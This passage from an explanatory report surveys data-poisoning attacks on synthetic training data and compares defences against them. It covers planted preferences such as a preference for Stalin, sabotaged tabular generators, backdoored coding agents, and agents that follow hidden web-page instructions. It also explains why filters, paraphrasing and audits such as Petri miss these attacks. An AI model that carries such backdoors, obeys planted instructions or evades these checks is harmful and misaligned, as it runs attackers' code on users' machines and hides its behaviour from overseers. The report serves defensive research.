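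They tested 11 defences, and none stopped the attack consistently. One was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real defender wouldn't have. It removed the preference for Stalin from GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%. The same judge and word-frequency filters caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a conspicuous trigger, so they work against cruder attacks.

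The share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the number instead of the share. One possible reason for the difference is that a rare trigger seldom appears in clean data, so clean examples can't teach the model to ignore it. A general preference affects many answers, so clean examples may counteract it.

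### Sabotaged generators

An attacker can also damage synthetic data without planting any particular content. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, consider organisations that can't share private records and release synthetic ones instead. The attacker could be the data owner, a company hired to run the generator, or someone who has broken into either's systems. The recipient can't check the synthetic records against the real ones, because the synthetic records are released to keep the real ones private.

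Researchers trained three kinds of generator on tables about income, law students and bank loans, then trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. In one attack, they reversed some of the labels in the real data before training the generator. This lowered the accuracy of a small neural network by 2.87% when they reversed 10% of the labels, 4.34% at 30%, and 44.03% at 50%. The large drop at 50% is expected, because the labels are binary and reversing a random half of them leaves no useful information.

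In another attack, they kept only the table's most important columns and discarded or blanked out the rest. Distance from the real data was a poor guide to how much harm this attack did. They describe the attack as strongest when it keeps the fewest columns, and by two of their three statistical measures of distance it was, but the neural network lost more accuracy with half of the columns left (23.04%) than with a tenth left (8.89%).

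Using a generator that was too simple lowered accuracy by about 1% to 2%. A loss this small would be hard to distinguish from one caused by an honest supplier's mediocre data, or from the accidental decline that can follow repeated training on synthetic data.

### Poisoned data for coding agents

Planted behaviour can do more direct harm if the second model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study published in November, examines attacks on coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. It focuses on post-training, when developers teach a general model a particular job. Poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

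Synthetic data could carry such an attack to other agents. Developers often train a new agent on records of an older agent's work. If the older agent visits a web page with a hidden instruction and follows it, the record shows the harmful action as part of a normal task. The attacker needs to control only the web page and doesn't need access to either agent's training data. A developer who keeps only the records of completed tasks may still keep this one, because the agent may have finished its assigned task while also following the hidden instruction.

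A poisoned agent is hard to identify before it produces training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally in almost all conditions. It also notes that in earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

### What each defence would catch

The table compares four ways to protect a synthetic-data pipeline. The filtering column and the result for paraphrasing against phantom transfer come mostly from experiments. The remaining entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

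| Attack | Filtering | Paraphrasing | Provenance records | Retained real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | Catches clumsy insertions, misses most blended ones | May reword the planted claim without removing it | Help to find affected datasets after discovery | Dilutes the planted text |
| Subliminal learning from numbers | Removes nothing that carries the trait | Has no wording to change | Show whether teacher and student share a base model | Probably weakens the trait |
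| Phantom transfer | Removes too few examples | Weakens the preference, sometimes by more than half | Show which model wrote the answers, but not its hidden prompt | Weakens the preference |
| Sabotaged generator | Catches impossible values, misses plausible wrong labels | Does not apply to tables | Show who could have altered the data | Reveals a loss of accuracy in testing |

Filtering is suited to detecting attacks that leave recognisable traces in individual examples. Filters can also compare whole datasets, but this requires a trustworthy reference. Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter that used a clean version of the same data as its reference, and it still flagged at most 5.4% of the poisoned examples.

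Paraphrasing replaces the teacher's wording with another model's. This could remove clues such as British vocabulary, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it would also keep a false statement an attacker had planted. The paraphrasing model could also add traits of its own, especially if it shares a base model with the student.

Provenance records show where each example came from, including the model that wrote it, that model's base model and any system prompt. A developer could use them to avoid training a student on numbers or code from a teacher with the same base model, and to find every dataset a generator contributed to if it turns out to have been poisoned. But records can't reveal a backdoor that nobody knows about, and a dishonest supplier can falsify them. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and on the trained model, but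 they did not test provenance.

Real data can help in training or in testing. Mixing equal amounts of real and VIA-infected synthetic data lowers an infection rate of 58% to 29%. That may weaken a general preference, but it would offer little protection from a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples. In an earlier experiment, an attacker chose which outputs a generator trained on next, and adding real data only partly undid the damage. The real data must also be clean, and web text collected now may already contain a poisoned model's answers.

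For tabular data, even a small set of real records could reveal a sabotaged generator, because a classifier trained on the synthetic records would do badly on the real ones. If privacy rules prevent the recipient from seeing real records, an independent auditor could run the test. The data owner's own test wouldn't be reliable, because the owner may be the saboteur.

Developers can also examine the trained model. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models that had acquired a preference for Reagan, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

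A developer could instead train a trial student on the synthetic data before using it for the main model. Feng and colleagues' results imply that the trial should use the same base model, training method and amount of data, since a trait that barely transfers with 10,000 examples may transfer strongly with 500,000. Such a trial would take about as much compute as the main training run. A trial that takes less compute could use low-rank LoRA, which picked up hidden traits from far fewer examples than full training did.
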